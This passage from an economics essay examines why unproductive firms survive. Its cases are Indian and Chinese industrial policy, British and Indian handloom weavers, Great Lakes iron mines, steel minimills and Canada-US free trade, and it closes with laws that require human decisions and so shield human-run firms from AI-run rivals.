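A single policy also explains only part of the large national estimates. Martin and colleagues cite a simulation by García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas in which ending the reservations would raise manufacturing output per worker by nearly 7%, whereas Hsieh and Klenow estimated that allocating capital and labor as efficiently as the United States does would raise TFP by 40% to 60%. Hsieh and Klenow also found that revenue TFP varied more in industries where reservations covered a larger share of output, which fits the later evidence.

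Other restrictions could weaken a reform. Until the 1980s, Indian manufacturers in many industries needed a licence to expand. When the government removed more of these licences in 1991, the spread of revenue TFP rose in the affected industries that still had many reserved products, and did not clearly change in the others. But plants whose efficiency was rising fast do seem to have found it easier to get labour and capital after the change, as the log gap in revenue TFP between them and plants with slow efficiency growth fell from 1.2 to 0.6.

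### Labour rules that grow stricter with size

Indian labour law also discouraged factories from growing and directly hindered closures. From the 1980s, a factory with 100 or more workers needed government permission to lay off workers or shut down. An owner with 99 workers might refuse a profitable order to avoid hiring one more, and the order could go to a less efficient rival. In November 2025, a new national labour code raised the threshold to 300 workers.

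Other labour rules start to apply at ten workers. Amirapu and Gechter (2020), in *Labor Regulations and the Cost of Corruption*, used the shortage of firms just above that size to estimate that the rules raised labour costs per worker by 35%. They linked part of the cost to inspectors who demand bribes. But Hsieh and Olken (2014), in *The Missing "Missing Middle"*, found no economically meaningful cluster of Indian firms just below the thresholds they examined. Hsieh and Klenow also found no significant relation between the strictness of state labour laws and the spread of revenue TFP.

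Martin and colleagues found that ending the product reservations created jobs mainly in states that were not classed as favourable to employers. If strict labour laws were the main obstacle to growth, it should have created fewer jobs in states whose laws favoured workers. This indirect evidence makes the case against size-based labour rules weaker than the case against reserved products. Reluctance to trust outside managers may keep some Indian firms small regardless of the law.

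### Chinese credit and local support

In China, state ownership is the clearest sign of favoured treatment in Hsieh and Klenow's data. State firms earned about a third less revenue than private Chinese firms from the same labour and capital. In 1998 and 2001, revenue TFP varied more in industries with more state firms. By 2005, after the restructuring of the state sector, this relation had disappeared. Hsieh and Klenow attributed 39% of the improvement in China's allocation of labour and capital over those years to the narrowing gap between state firms and others. The restructuring is another policy reversal that supports their interpretation, although China was also joining the World Trade Organization and changing in many other ways.

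Local governments have reasons to protect private firms as well. Since 2016 they have kept half of the value-added tax collected in their area, which a factory may owe even if it makes no profit. Factory closures also reduce employment and growth, which can hurt local officials' careers. Local governments can offer firms cheap land, loans from local banks, and investment from government funds. In 2020, for example, investors backed by the city of Hefei put 7 billion yuan into NIO, an electric carmaker that was running out of money. Hefei later sold much of its stake at a large profit, but NIO still lost about 22 billion yuan in 2024.

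A city that saves its carmaker gets most of the benefit, while carmakers elsewhere bear much of the cost through lower prices. If many cities do the same, an industry can have far more factories than it needs, and none of the weaker ones will close.

*Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), estimated that China's subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries cost about 4% of GDP a year, and that the resulting misallocation lowered the country's TFP by about 1.2%. This is much smaller than Hsieh and Klenow's 30%, but the estimate covers only identifiable policies. It may miss informal support, such as a bank not pressing a local factory to repay its loans.

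### The campaign against price wars

By 2025, Chinese makers of cars, solar panels and batteries were cutting prices so much that many were selling at a loss. Officials called this "involution", meaning competition that keeps intensifying but leaves no one better off. In July 2025, a commission led by President Xi Jinping called for an end to disorderly price-cutting and for outdated factories to close. A revised competition law, in force since October 2025, forbids online platforms from making sellers price below cost. The government had already restricted local subsidies in August 2024 by barring officials from giving particular firms tax breaks or other selective help without proper authority.

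The campaign combines measures that strengthen selection with measures that weaken it. Suppose one plant can make polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels, for 35 yuan a kilogram and another for 50. At a price of 40 yuan, the second plant loses money and should eventually close. If officials persuade the industry to cut output until the price reaches 55, both plants make a profit. A ban on selling below a producer's own costs still lets the first plant undercut the second, but a minimum price based on the industry's average costs could prevent that.

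Polysilicon prices rose by roughly half in the summer of 2025, after Chinese officials pressed producers to stop selling at a loss. In December, leading producers set up a joint company to reduce the industry's excess capacity. If the company pays owners to close high-cost plants, it could persuade those who resisted closing despite their losses. But the producers could also use it to fix prices, and in January 2026 the market regulator warned them not to agree on output or prices.

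In April 2026 China ended its tax rebate on exported solar panels, which had been worth 9% of their value. This is a clearer break with supporting weak firms than pressing manufacturers to raise prices, because it removes support from every exporter without telling the efficient ones to charge more. Local governments may still decide which plants close, since a city can replace the lost rebate with a cheaper loan.

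## Producers who stay in business by accepting falling returns

Some inefficient producers last for decades with little help because they accept lower incomes as their rivals get cheaper. The most famous example is the handloom weavers of the British cotton industry, whose trade took about fifty years to disappear after factories began using power looms. For most of that time, the weavers were very poor.

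### When a producer stays

A producer has a reason to stay in business as long as

income from sales ≥ running costs + what its people could earn elsewhere

Running costs include materials and repairs. Past spending on equipment and training does not count, because the producer cannot get it back by leaving. The exception is whatever the equipment could still be sold for.

Suppose a family weaves 100 metres of cloth a week on its own looms and spends $100 on yarn and repairs. If its members could together earn $200 a week elsewhere, they will keep weaving at any price above $3 a metre. A newcomer would also have to buy looms. If these cost $50 a week over their lifetime, the newcomer needs $3.50 a metre. At a price of $3.20, the family stays but no newcomer has a reason to join.

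Suppose a firm uses identical looms in a town where its weavers could earn $400 a week in other jobs, so it needs $5 a metre to break even. If a modern factory pushes the price down to $4, the firm loses $100 a week and has to close unless its workers accept lower pay, as the Rath meatpackers did. The family still has $300 left after its costs and carries on. It is no more efficient than the firm, but it survives because its members have no better alternative, like some of the small-business owners whom Gimeno and colleagues studied.

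If the other jobs near the family disappeared, it would accept even less than $3. But if food and rent cost $150 a week and nobody in the family has another income, it cannot go on for long at a price below $2.50.

### The British handloom weavers

Spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap from the 1770s, but people still wove it into cloth by hand, mostly at home, so weavers were suddenly in demand. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) cites a suggestion that weavers in these good years worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings (£2). In *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2016) argues that this high pay eventually ruined the weavers, because it encouraged engineers to perfect a weaving machine. The clergyman Edmund Cartwright spent decades and his whole fortune on one, but power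 looms could not seriously challenge hand weavers until the 1820s.

The following figures come mainly from the statistician George Henry Wood, whose tables Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce.

| Year | Hand weavers | Factory weavers | Power looms | Hand weaver's weekly pay, in shillings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | – | 20 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | – |
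| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 | 8.3 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | – | 6.3 (in 1830) |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | at least 100,000 | – |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | – | – |

Between 1806 and 1820, hand weavers' pay fell by more than half, yet their number rose by 30%. Looms were cheap and plain weaving was easy to learn, so anyone with poor prospects elsewhere could join. Newcomers had spent nothing on looms or training, so past spending cannot explain the increase.

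Acemoglu and Johnson connect the fall in weavers' pay with the spread of power looms, but most of the fall came before power looms were widely used, which Allen and Duncan Bythell, in *The Handloom Weavers*, both date to the 1820s. In 1813 there was about one power loom for every 90 hand weavers, and the early machines were hardly faster than a handloom. Near the Lancashire town of Colne, a weaving family's weekly earnings fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to 27 in 1816. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of the period, says machinery cannot be blamed for the weavers' distress around 1813. Falling prices after the Napoleonic Wars account for some of the drop in money wages, but Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' purchasing power also more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

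The weavers probably contributed to the early fall, because their numbers grew and each worked longer. *The Industrial Revolution* describes how they responded to lower rates by working extra hours, which increased the supply of cloth. Suppose a weaver needs 10 shillings a week and earns 1 shilling (12 pence) per piece of cloth, so he has to make ten pieces. If the rate falls to 8 pence, he has to make fifteen. If every weaver does the same, output rises by half and the rate falls further. A firm paying market wages would have cut its output instead.

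Power looms did matter from the 1820s. By the middle of the decade one could weave up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and one boy could mind two of them. By 1833 the family near Colne earned 12 shillings a week. After paying for rent and loom repairs, it had 7.75 shillings left to feed and clothe six people, compared with 46.75 in 1814. Its earnings had fallen by 77%, but the amount left for food and clothes had fallen by 83%, because rent and repairs had hardly become cheaper.

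Low pay also gave the weavers more time before machines replaced them. On Allen's account, high wages made it profitable to develop weaving machines, so falling wages should have made it less urgent to install them. A power loom that replaces several hand weavers saves a mill owner much less when each of them earns 6 shillings a week instead of 20.

Factories took over plain, coarse cloth first. Fine muslins and patterned cloths stayed with hand weavers longest, because early power looms tended to break delicate yarn and were awkward to set up for a new pattern. But the pay for fine work fell long before machines could do it. In 1835 a parliamentary committee published average weekly earnings for weaving a cloth that power looms did not yet make. Those earnings fell from nearly 27 shillings in 1797–1804 to 20 in 1804–11, less than 15 in 1811–18, about 9 in 1818–25 and just over 6 in 1825–32.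 Weavers who lost their work on plain cloth could presumably switch to finer cloth, which would have kept its price down too.

According to the local history site Cotton Town, manufacturers who installed power looms still gave work to hand weavers but laid them off first when trade was bad. Mills lost nothing by leaving hand weavers idle, whereas they had money tied up in their power looms. In the slump of 1825–27, perhaps half to three-quarters of hand weavers had too little work or none, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*.

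### Why the weavers did not leave

Historians disagree about why so many weavers stayed in the trade. David Landes put it down to obstinacy, saying they would not give up their independence for factory discipline, even for better pay. E. P. Thompson also stressed their dislike of the factories, though with far more sympathy. At home a family worked together and chose its own mealtimes. Bythell emphasized the lack of other work, and thought weavers left the trade slowly until factory jobs of all kinds multiplied from the 1820s.

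Employment figures for the early years support Bythell. Cotton factories employed 90,000 people in 1806 and 126,000 in 1820. Those 36,000 extra jobs could have employed only a fraction of the hand weavers, however much they wanted to leave.

A shortage of other jobs explains less fully why people kept weaving by hand in later years. Allen calculates that by 1840 building labourers in Lancashire earned three times as much as hand weavers, yet well over 100,000 people were still weaving by hand. John Lyons's 1989 study of Lancashire weaving families suggests one reason. Women and children made up most of the early factory workforce, so a middle-aged weaver might find that the mill would hire his daughter but not him. If her wages paid for the family's food, he could go on weaving for less than it cost to live. A study of individual weavers' pay would then make their households look poorer than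 they were and less able to keep weaving.

But most weavers eventually left the trade. If people wove for 45 years and nobody new joined, retirement alone would have reduced their number by about 42% between 1831 and 1850. It fell by 83%. Early deaths explain some of the difference, but many weavers must have found other work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they preferred poverty to the factory.

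### Handloom weaving in India

In India, handloom weaving has survived power looms for much longer. The 2019–20 census found 2.67 million handloom weavers and another 850,000 people in related work, according to NCAER's *Counting Handloom Weavers in India*. These figures overstate how many people compete with machines for a living, because many women in Assam weave part-time for their own households. Assam has about 41% of the weavers, according to the Press Information Bureau's *State/UT-wise number of handloom weavers and allied workers*.

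Low pay is part of the reason India's handloom weavers stay in business. Two-thirds of weaver households earned less than 5,000 rupees (about $70) a month, according to PARI's *Fourth All India Handloom Census 2019-2020*. Village Square, a website about rural India, reports that competition from power looms and mills leaves weavers with less than half the official minimum wage. Low pay may be the only reason weavers can still sell the cheapest cloth. Frontline's *A great tradition in decline* describes plain Indian sheeting as competitive only because weavers earn so little.

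Other weavers make cloth that customers see as different from machine-made cloth, such as saris in a regional pattern. Handlooms have lost much of the cheap end of the market but gained ground at the more expensive end. This keeps up demand for hand-woven cloth but does not make the weavers well off. One weaver of Pochampally saris said in 2021 that he earned 9,500 rupees a month for working 10 to 12 hours a day (The Week's *Bandhej, Ikkat and Zari are everywhere, but India's artisans are struggling*, 2026). That is nearly twice what most weaver households live on, but less than 2,000 rupees for each sari. Buyers do not have to pay weavers much more when many people can weave a pattern and few of them have better work available.

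State support is harder to assess. Indian law reserves certain products for handlooms, much as it once reserved others for small factories. Gaon Connection's *The handloom industry is receiving one blow after the other* reports that the government halved the list from 22 products to 11 in 1995 and that nobody now enforces it. Millions of people still weave, so the reservation cannot be what keeps most of them in business. The trade publication Textile Value Chain credits financial assistance and welfare schemes instead. This support could well work together with low pay, because a family that receives a grant or subsidized food can sell its cloth for less.

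### Where this kind of survival ends

A producer can accept falling returns for only so long, and the larger its rival's advantage, the sooner it reaches that limit. British hand spinners reached it much faster than the weavers. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, a mill with powered machines needed 300. To match the mill's labour cost per pound, a hand spinner would have had to work for less than a hundredth of a mill worker's hourly pay. Allen reports that women who spun at home earned 12 pence a day in 1770 and 5 pence by 1795, when spinning was hardly worth their time.

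The hand weavers' position was bad but not as hopeless. To compete with one boy running two power looms, a weaver had to accept about a fifteenth of the boy's pay for the same hours. In practice the weaver could earn somewhat more than that, because the mill also had to pay for its looms, building and steam engine. The gap was even smaller on fine cloth.

The trade can also end because the young leave. Suppose that moving to a town and learning a new job costs $10,000 and raises a weaver's income by $1,000 a year. The move pays for itself after ten years, so it makes sense at 20 but not at 60. The average age of the remaining weavers rises, and their number can stay fairly steady for a while before it collapses. The number of British hand weavers fell by about 7% a year from 1831 to 1839, 10% a year from 1839 to 1850, and 19% a year from 1850 to 1862.

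India shows signs of the same process. The number of households in handloom work rose by 13% between the last two censuses, according to The Asian Age's *Most weavers earn less than Rs 10,000*, but the number of workers fell. The average household now has only 1.12 workers, so weaving is mostly no longer a job for the whole family. *The last handloom weaver of Gobindapur* (Bhowmik and Roy, 2024) describes a man in his seventies who still works at his loom in a village in Tripura. The other weavers have moved away because they could not earn enough.

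### What the weavers suggest about AI

Acemoglu and Johnson use the handloom weavers to argue that people do not automatically share in the gains from new machines. Wages depend on how much output one more worker would add, and a machine can reduce that amount even while it raises the average output per worker. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book conceding that it could. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' troubles helped change his mind, although they have found no single event that changed it.

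Acemoglu and Johnson expect AI to raise wages only if it creates new tasks for people or expands other work that needs them, as cheap yarn once expanded weaving. Workers also need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. British weavers lacked it, since most could not vote or legally form unions. Acemoglu and Johnson worry that employers will instead use AI to replace workers and monitor the rest, though they think companies and governments could choose otherwise.

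The weavers are weaker evidence for this than they first appear, because so much of the fall in their pay came before power looms were common. Pay fell early on because too many people crowded into the trade and had nowhere else to go. Machines can cause that crowding, but so can a growing population or a slump.

The economist Noah Smith thinks the comparison misleads for a different reason. Acemoglu and Johnson's earlier book, *Power and Progress*, blames textile machines for stagnant incomes in industrial Britain. In a *Book review* on his site Noahpinion, Smith points out that later versions of the same machines arrived in China and Bangladesh while wages there were rising fast. Incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. He also doubts that anyone can reliably sort technologies into those that replace workers and those that create tasks for them, since electricity did both.

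Smith's examples are persuasive evidence that textile machines need not impoverish a country, but they are weaker evidence about how the people replaced by the machines fared. Many Chinese garment workers had come from farms and earned more in the factory, whereas the British hand weavers already had a trade to lose. Fast growth should also make an outdated trade disappear sooner, because its members can leave for better jobs instead of accepting falling pay to stay.

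*Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) argues that discussions of AI and unemployment dwell on handloom weavers and overlook the earlier and more significant destruction of hand spinning. If the spinners were the model, we would expect displaced producers to stay in business for a much shorter time than the weavers did.

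## What happened when protected producers met strong competitors

British hand weavers faced overcrowding, a post-war slump and the power loom within a few decades, so historians struggle to separate their effects. The effect of competition is easier to isolate when a protection disappears at a known time, for reasons outside the industry. This happened to the iron mines around the Great Lakes in the early 1980s.

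### Iron ore on the Great Lakes

For nearly a century, mines in Minnesota and a few others nearby supplied all the iron ore for the steelworks between Chicago and Pittsburgh. Schmitz (2005), in a study that shares the title *What Determines Productivity?* with Syverson's survey, explains that distance protected them. The only serious foreign threat came from Brazil, whose mines already sold ore in Europe. Shipping it to Chicago instead would pay only if the Chicago price was higher than

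European price + (shipping cost to Chicago − shipping cost to Europe)

In 1994, a ton of Brazilian pellets (ore baked into small balls) sold for $38.03 in Europe, including $6.50 for shipping. Shipping a ton to Chicago cost $24.35. Replacing the European shipping cost with the Chicago one gives $55.88, the most the Great Lakes mines could charge before Brazilian ore became a threat. That was 47% more than the European price.

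The mines lost this protection after steel production in the United States and Europe collapsed between 1979 and 1982. The price Brazilian mines received for ore bound for Europe then fell by over 25%, which lowered, dollar for dollar, the price at which it was worthwhile for them to sell in Chicago. Brazilian pellets would have cost over 20% more in Chicago than local ones in 1978, but over 20% less by the early 1980s.

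Output per hour in Minnesota's pellet mines showed little trend in the 1970s. By 1984 it was 55% above its 1980 level, and by 1987 it was 122% above. The mines also got more out of their materials and equipment. In Canada, where Schmitz could calculate the industry's total factor productivity (TFP), it rose by 48% between 1981 and 1989. These gains were enough to keep Brazilian ore out of the region.

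Schmitz attributes most of the improvement to new work rules. Before the crisis, the rules barred machine operators from changing a fuse or tightening a bolt, so they had to wait for a repair worker. Some mines divided repair work into almost 30 job types, so a welder might have to wait for a pipefitter. During these waits, machines stood idle and furnaces heated to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit kept burning fuel.

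Relaxing these rules raises output per worker because mines need fewer repair workers and their machines run more of the time. Suppose a mine has 100 workers, half of them repair staff, and its machines run 60% of the time. If operators take over simple repairs, the mine might need only 20 repair workers and run its machines 84% of the time. It would then produce 40% more with 70 workers, doubling output per worker without new equipment. At Minntac, Minnesota's largest mine, repair work fell from 50–55% of all hours to about 28%. Total employment halved, and output returned to its pre-crisis level.

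Part of the case that work rules explain the productivity gain is that other explanations fail. Of the eight pellet mines open in Minnesota in 1980, one closed for good and another closed for about three years. Closures never accounted for more than 7% of the industry's productivity gain since 1980, while improvements within mines accounted for at least 73%. The industry adopted no major new technology in these years, and its workers' average skill hardly changed.

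The direct evidence is also good. The mine that closed for three years reopened without a union in 1990, and within a few years its productivity was four times its 1980 level, while no other surviving mine had much more than tripled its own. At Robe River, an Australian iron mine that faced no crisis, output per worker tripled in the five years after new owners abolished similar rules in 1986. This strengthens the case that the rules were wasteful, but it also shows that determined owners can sometimes end them without a foreign rival.

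Competition between the local mines had not ended these practices because a new mine had to open where the ore was, and so faced the same union and local taxes. When Inland Steel opened a mine in the late 1970s, its union contract was essentially the same as the other mines'. Greenwood and Weiss (2013), in *Mining Surplus*, model an industry in which firms and unions share the extra profits that weak competition allows. Their model explains high wages better than it explains idle machines, which benefited nobody. Schmitz suggests that the groups involved could not agree on how to divide the savings, or did not trust one another to keep a bargain. Garicano and Rayo describe the same obstacle to reform inside failing organizations. Many miners changed their practices voluntarily once their mines were otherwise likely to close.

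The slump in steel might have forced these reforms even without Brazilian ore. In *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez compared iron ore industries around the world during the slump, when steel output fell by about a third around the Atlantic but very little around the Pacific. Productivity soared in the United States and Canada and changed little in Australia and Brazil. But the slump and the new competition hit the same mines, so this comparison cannot fully separate their effects. The American steel industry was also in deep trouble and adopted far more new technology than the mines did, yet its output per hour rose by 63% between 1980 and 1988, compared with 103% in iron ore. Schmitz argues that steel improved less because nobody doubted that some of the industry would survive.

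### Steel minimills

The steelworks also faced a new competitor, the minimill, which melts scrap in an electric furnace and can be much smaller than a traditional integrated mill. An integrated mill makes iron from ore and coke in a blast furnace, then turns the iron into steel. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, followed American steel plants of both kinds from 1963 to 2002.

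Minimills had about 7.5% higher TFP than integrated mills on average over the period, a small lead compared with the nearly twofold gap between strong and weak plants in a typical industry. The minimills' cost advantage was sometimes larger. Around 1982, integrated mills paid almost 20% more for their materials and fuel, mainly because they used more energy. By a rough calculation, this alone raised their total costs by about a tenth.

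Minimills gained market share much faster in steel bars than in steel sheet. They made 24% of American hot-rolled steel bars in 1977, 40% in 1982 and 81% in 2002. Their bar sales grew about 11% a year relative to those of integrated mills. At that rate, a producer with half of a market would have 90% of it in 21 years. But in 1997 minimills still made only about 15% of steel sheet, because the steel from their electric furnaces was at first too poor for sheet and began to improve enough only in the mid-1980s. Power looms had likewise taken over coarse cloth long before fine muslin.

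An integrated plant could not become a minimill, so it could reform less than an iron mine could. About a third of the steel plants open in 1963 were still open in 2002. Among integrated plants, those that made only sheet were about 31 percentage points more likely to survive than those that made only bars. The estimate is imprecise because it covers only 78 plants, but it fits the pattern of minimill sales.

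By 2002, the remaining integrated mills were about as productive as minimills. The published version of the study (2015) describes this as a resurgence among the survivors. In the 2013 version's figures, the TFP of integrated mills as a group rose by about 24%. Most of this rise came from closures, new plants and the movement of sales to better plants, while improvements within plants contributed 9 percentage points.

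A steel company could survive the new technology by investing in it, even as its old plants closed. About 9% of firms owned both kinds of mill, and these firms produced 43% of the industry's output. The industry's workforce still shrank from about 500,000 to 100,000 between 1960 and 2000, while steel output fell only from 130 to 110 million tons.

Minimills spread gradually, so other changes could have contributed. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that growing imports explain at most a third of the industry's productivity growth. Imports also rose by similar amounts in bars and sheet, so they cannot easily explain why integrated mills lost the bar market but kept the sheet market.

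### Free trade between Canada and the United States

A 10% tariff lets a domestic plant stay competitive with costs up to about 10% above a foreign rival's. On 1 January 1989, Canada and the United States began phasing out tariffs on each other's manufactures over periods of up to ten years. Canada's tariffs on American goods had averaged 8.1%, but were above 10% in a quarter of industries.

In *The Long and Short of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*, Trefler (2004) asked whether the Canadian industries that lost more protection changed more. He compared each industry's growth between 1988 and 1996 with its growth between 1980 and 1986, so that he would not blame free trade for a decline that had already begun. Both periods included a deep recession, which makes them easier to compare.

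In the third of industries where Canada cut tariffs most, the cuts averaged 10 percentage points. They reduced employment in these industries by 12% and raised output per hour by 15%. Pay also rose by 5%. If that was because the remaining workers were more skilled, the true productivity gain was closer to 10%. Across all manufacturing, the agreement reduced employment by about 100,000 jobs, or 5%.

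Trefler could not track openings and closures, though the 2001 version of his paper found about 10% fewer plants in industries with large tariff cuts. At plants that stayed open, the estimated gain in output per hour from the cuts was only 8%, which could have been due to chance. He concluded that much of the 15% came from business moving to more productive plants.

Lileeva (2008), in *Trade Liberalization and Productivity Dynamics*, found the same shift in data on closures. Surprisingly, the tariff cuts led to more closures among moderately productive plants that did not export, but had little effect on closures among the least productive quarter of plants. That quarter made only about 5% of total output, so closing all of it would have raised the industry's average productivity only slightly.

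The weakest plants may have survived because they competed little with American factories. Holmes and Stevens's distinction between large makers of standard goods and small makers of custom goods would explain this. Kovak and Morrow (2024), in *The Long-Run Labor Market Effects of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*, use the same idea to explain why Canada's tariff cuts increased layoffs most at large firms.

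Kovak and Morrow followed individual workers for 16 years and found much less lasting harm than might be expected from the job losses. Workers in industries that lost more protection earned less from their original employers, but they made up the difference by working in other factories, construction and services. Many moved to related industries that were gaining from American tariff cuts. Workers do not always adjust this smoothly, since later competition from China caused mass layoffs in Canada. Workers who can find other work have less reason than the Rath meatpackers or the hand weavers to keep an outdated producer going.

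Both kinds of adjustment also appeared in Chile, which opened its economy without such a trading partner. Pavcnik (2000), in *Trade Liberalization, Exit, and Productivity Improvements*, found that plants competing with imports became more productive and that output moved from less to more efficient producers.

### Laggards that fell further behind

Stronger competition can also discourage a weak firm from improving. Suppose a machine costs $1 million and saves $10 on each unit. If the firm expects to sell 150,000 units over the machine's life, it would save $1.5 million, so the machine is worth buying. If a rival takes half of those sales, the machine saves only $750,000, so the firm keeps its old equipment and falls further behind.

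There is some evidence of this in Canada. Lileeva cites work by Baggs, Head and Ries, who found that American tariff cuts sped up productivity growth at Canada's more productive firms and slowed it at the less productive ones. This is probably because Canadian exporters used their new American sales to expand at home too, taking business from firms that did not export. But the same research found that Canada's own tariff cuts had the opposite effect on each group. Competition from imports therefore seems to have pushed the less productive firms to improve, while competition from growing Canadian firms seems to have held them back.

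The iron mines' spending on new equipment also fell in the 1980s, to a record low relative to output, because managers were unsure that anyone would want the ore. The mines became more productive by making better use of the machines they already had, and gains of this kind run out. Output per hour in Minnesota's mines was no higher in 1995 than in 1987. Productivity at one mine, National, rose sharply again in 1993–94, but only after the mine had again come close to shutting and new owners had demanded further changes in work rules.

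### How quickly protection failed

| | Great Lakes iron ore | Steel bars | Canadian industries with the deepest tariff cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's advantage | Price over 20% lower | TFP about 7.5% higher, plus cheaper inputs around 1982 | Tariffs lower by 10 percentage points on average |
| Time for most of the change | About 7 years | About 25 years | About 8 years |
| Who reformed | Nearly all the mines | Some integrated mills | Mainly exporters, helped by American tariff cuts |
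| Who closed | One of Minnesota's eight pellet mines for good, another for three years | Many integrated mills that made bars | Moderately productive plants that did not export |

The advantages are not strictly comparable, since one is a price, one is mostly a measure of efficiency and one is a tax. The eight years for Canada are just the period Trefler studied. Still, protection seems to fail fastest when the rival can already supply the market. Brazil had working mines that were short of customers, and the United States already supplied about 80% of Canada's imports. Minimill owners had to build their plants and then learn to make sheet. When India stopped reserving products for small firms, the larger producers also had to expand first, and the established small firms shrank by only 6% on average.

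In 1979, the Great Lakes mines had wasteful work rules that had lasted for decades without driving any mine out of business. All the mines had similar rules, so none could undercut the others by much. Their survival therefore didn't show that selection was too weak to threaten them. An inefficient organization may last a long time only because no strong rival has arrived yet. The usual estimates of how strongly low productivity predicts closure describe how firms fare against their existing rivals, so they may not hold when a stronger one arrives. Even then, the arrival need not be fatal. Seven of the eight Minnesota mines were operating in the early 1990s, after giving up many of the practices that had made them inefficient.

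## Licensing, liability and laws that require a human decision

A law can keep out a rival no matter how low its price, whereas Brazilian ore could reach Chicago once it was cheap enough. Illinois, for example, bars companies from offering AI therapy, even for free. The Illinois law is a human-decision mandate, a law that requires a person to make, approve or be present for a decision. Such mandates could protect human-run organizations from much cheaper AI-run ones, unless the AI-run firms can hire the people the law requires.

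*Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) sorts American rules by whether they specify who may do the work, who must be present, who decides, who controls the machine, or who bears responsibility. Occupational licences, which specify who may do the work, are the most familiar kind, and around a fifth of American jobs require some such certification.

### The main kinds of rule

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy. They may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and keep notes, but not to hold therapeutic conversations, detect clients' emotions, or produce treatment plans that they haven't reviewed. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar ban in 2025, and five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026, according to Becker's *5 states restrict AI therapy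 chatbots in 2026* (2026). Many of these laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Newsday reports, so people can still use them for emotional support.

Older licensing laws can stop machines even if they don't mention AI. Rinehart cites a federal court ruling that let North Carolina treat a drone operator's maps and models as unlicensed surveying.

Some rules require a person to be present. Since June 2024, most American trains have needed at least two crew members. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld this requirement in August 2026 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. Smaller railways can run some trains with one person after notifying the regulator, but the largest must first show that one person would be at least as safe as two. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to open one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts.

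California's 2024 health insurance law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision. The ban does not mention approvals, so insurers may be able to automate those. Seven more states passed laws on AI in insurance decisions in 2026, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026), bringing the total to more than a dozen. None of these laws can apply to employers who insure their own workers, because federal law governs those plans.

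A law can preserve a job after much of its work has been automated. Software flies an airliner for most of a typical journey, for example, but US federal rules still require two pilots.

Company law requires people who can be held responsible for the firm. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. British companies need at least one such director. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company must personally certify its accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

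The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers many industries. Article 22 gives people a right not to face fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that other laws allow, though people can usually still ask for a human to reconsider. Britain inherited this rule and relaxed it in 2025.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee, override and stop them. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, according to the National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the technical standards before they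 had to comply.

### Protecting a job or protecting a firm

A law can protect a job without protecting the firm that provides it. Suppose a human-run clinic charges $150 for a therapy session, spending $100 on the therapist and $50 on rent, billing and management. An AI-run clinic that cuts the $50 of overhead to $25 can charge $125 and pay its therapist the same. The Illinois law appears to allow this, as long as a licensed person conducts every session. The human-run clinic might then close, even though the therapists would all keep their work.

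The burden on an AI-run firm depends on whether it needs more people as it grows.

| What the law fixes | Example | Status in late 2026 | People an AI-run firm would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | Therapy in Illinois | In force since August 2025 | A therapist for every session |
| Who must be present | American train crews | Upheld in August 2026 | Usually two for every train |
| Who decides | Insurance denials in California | In force since January 2025 | Enough professionals to review each denial |
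| Who controls the machine | American airliners | In force | Two pilots for every flight |
| Who bears responsibility | Directors of Delaware companies | In force | One |

A company with sales of $100 million could pay a director $200,000 a year, or 0.2% of its sales, to do little more than sign documents. A railway that runs twice as many trains needs twice as many crew members, so it gains much less from automating the driving. But it could still save money by letting AI systems set prices, plan routes and schedule maintenance, and a human-run rival would have to pay for the same crews.

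Restrictions on ownership come closer to protecting the firm itself. Most American states allow only lawyers to own law firms, though Arizona dropped this rule in 2021. Many states also restrict companies from practising medicine. Investors often get round this by having a friendly doctor own the clinic on paper while their management company runs the business. An AI-run management company could presumably use the same arrangement.

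A director who signs whatever the software proposes also takes a risk. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee their company, and shareholders can sue those who don't. This risk may lead careful people to ask for real control, or just for a higher fee.

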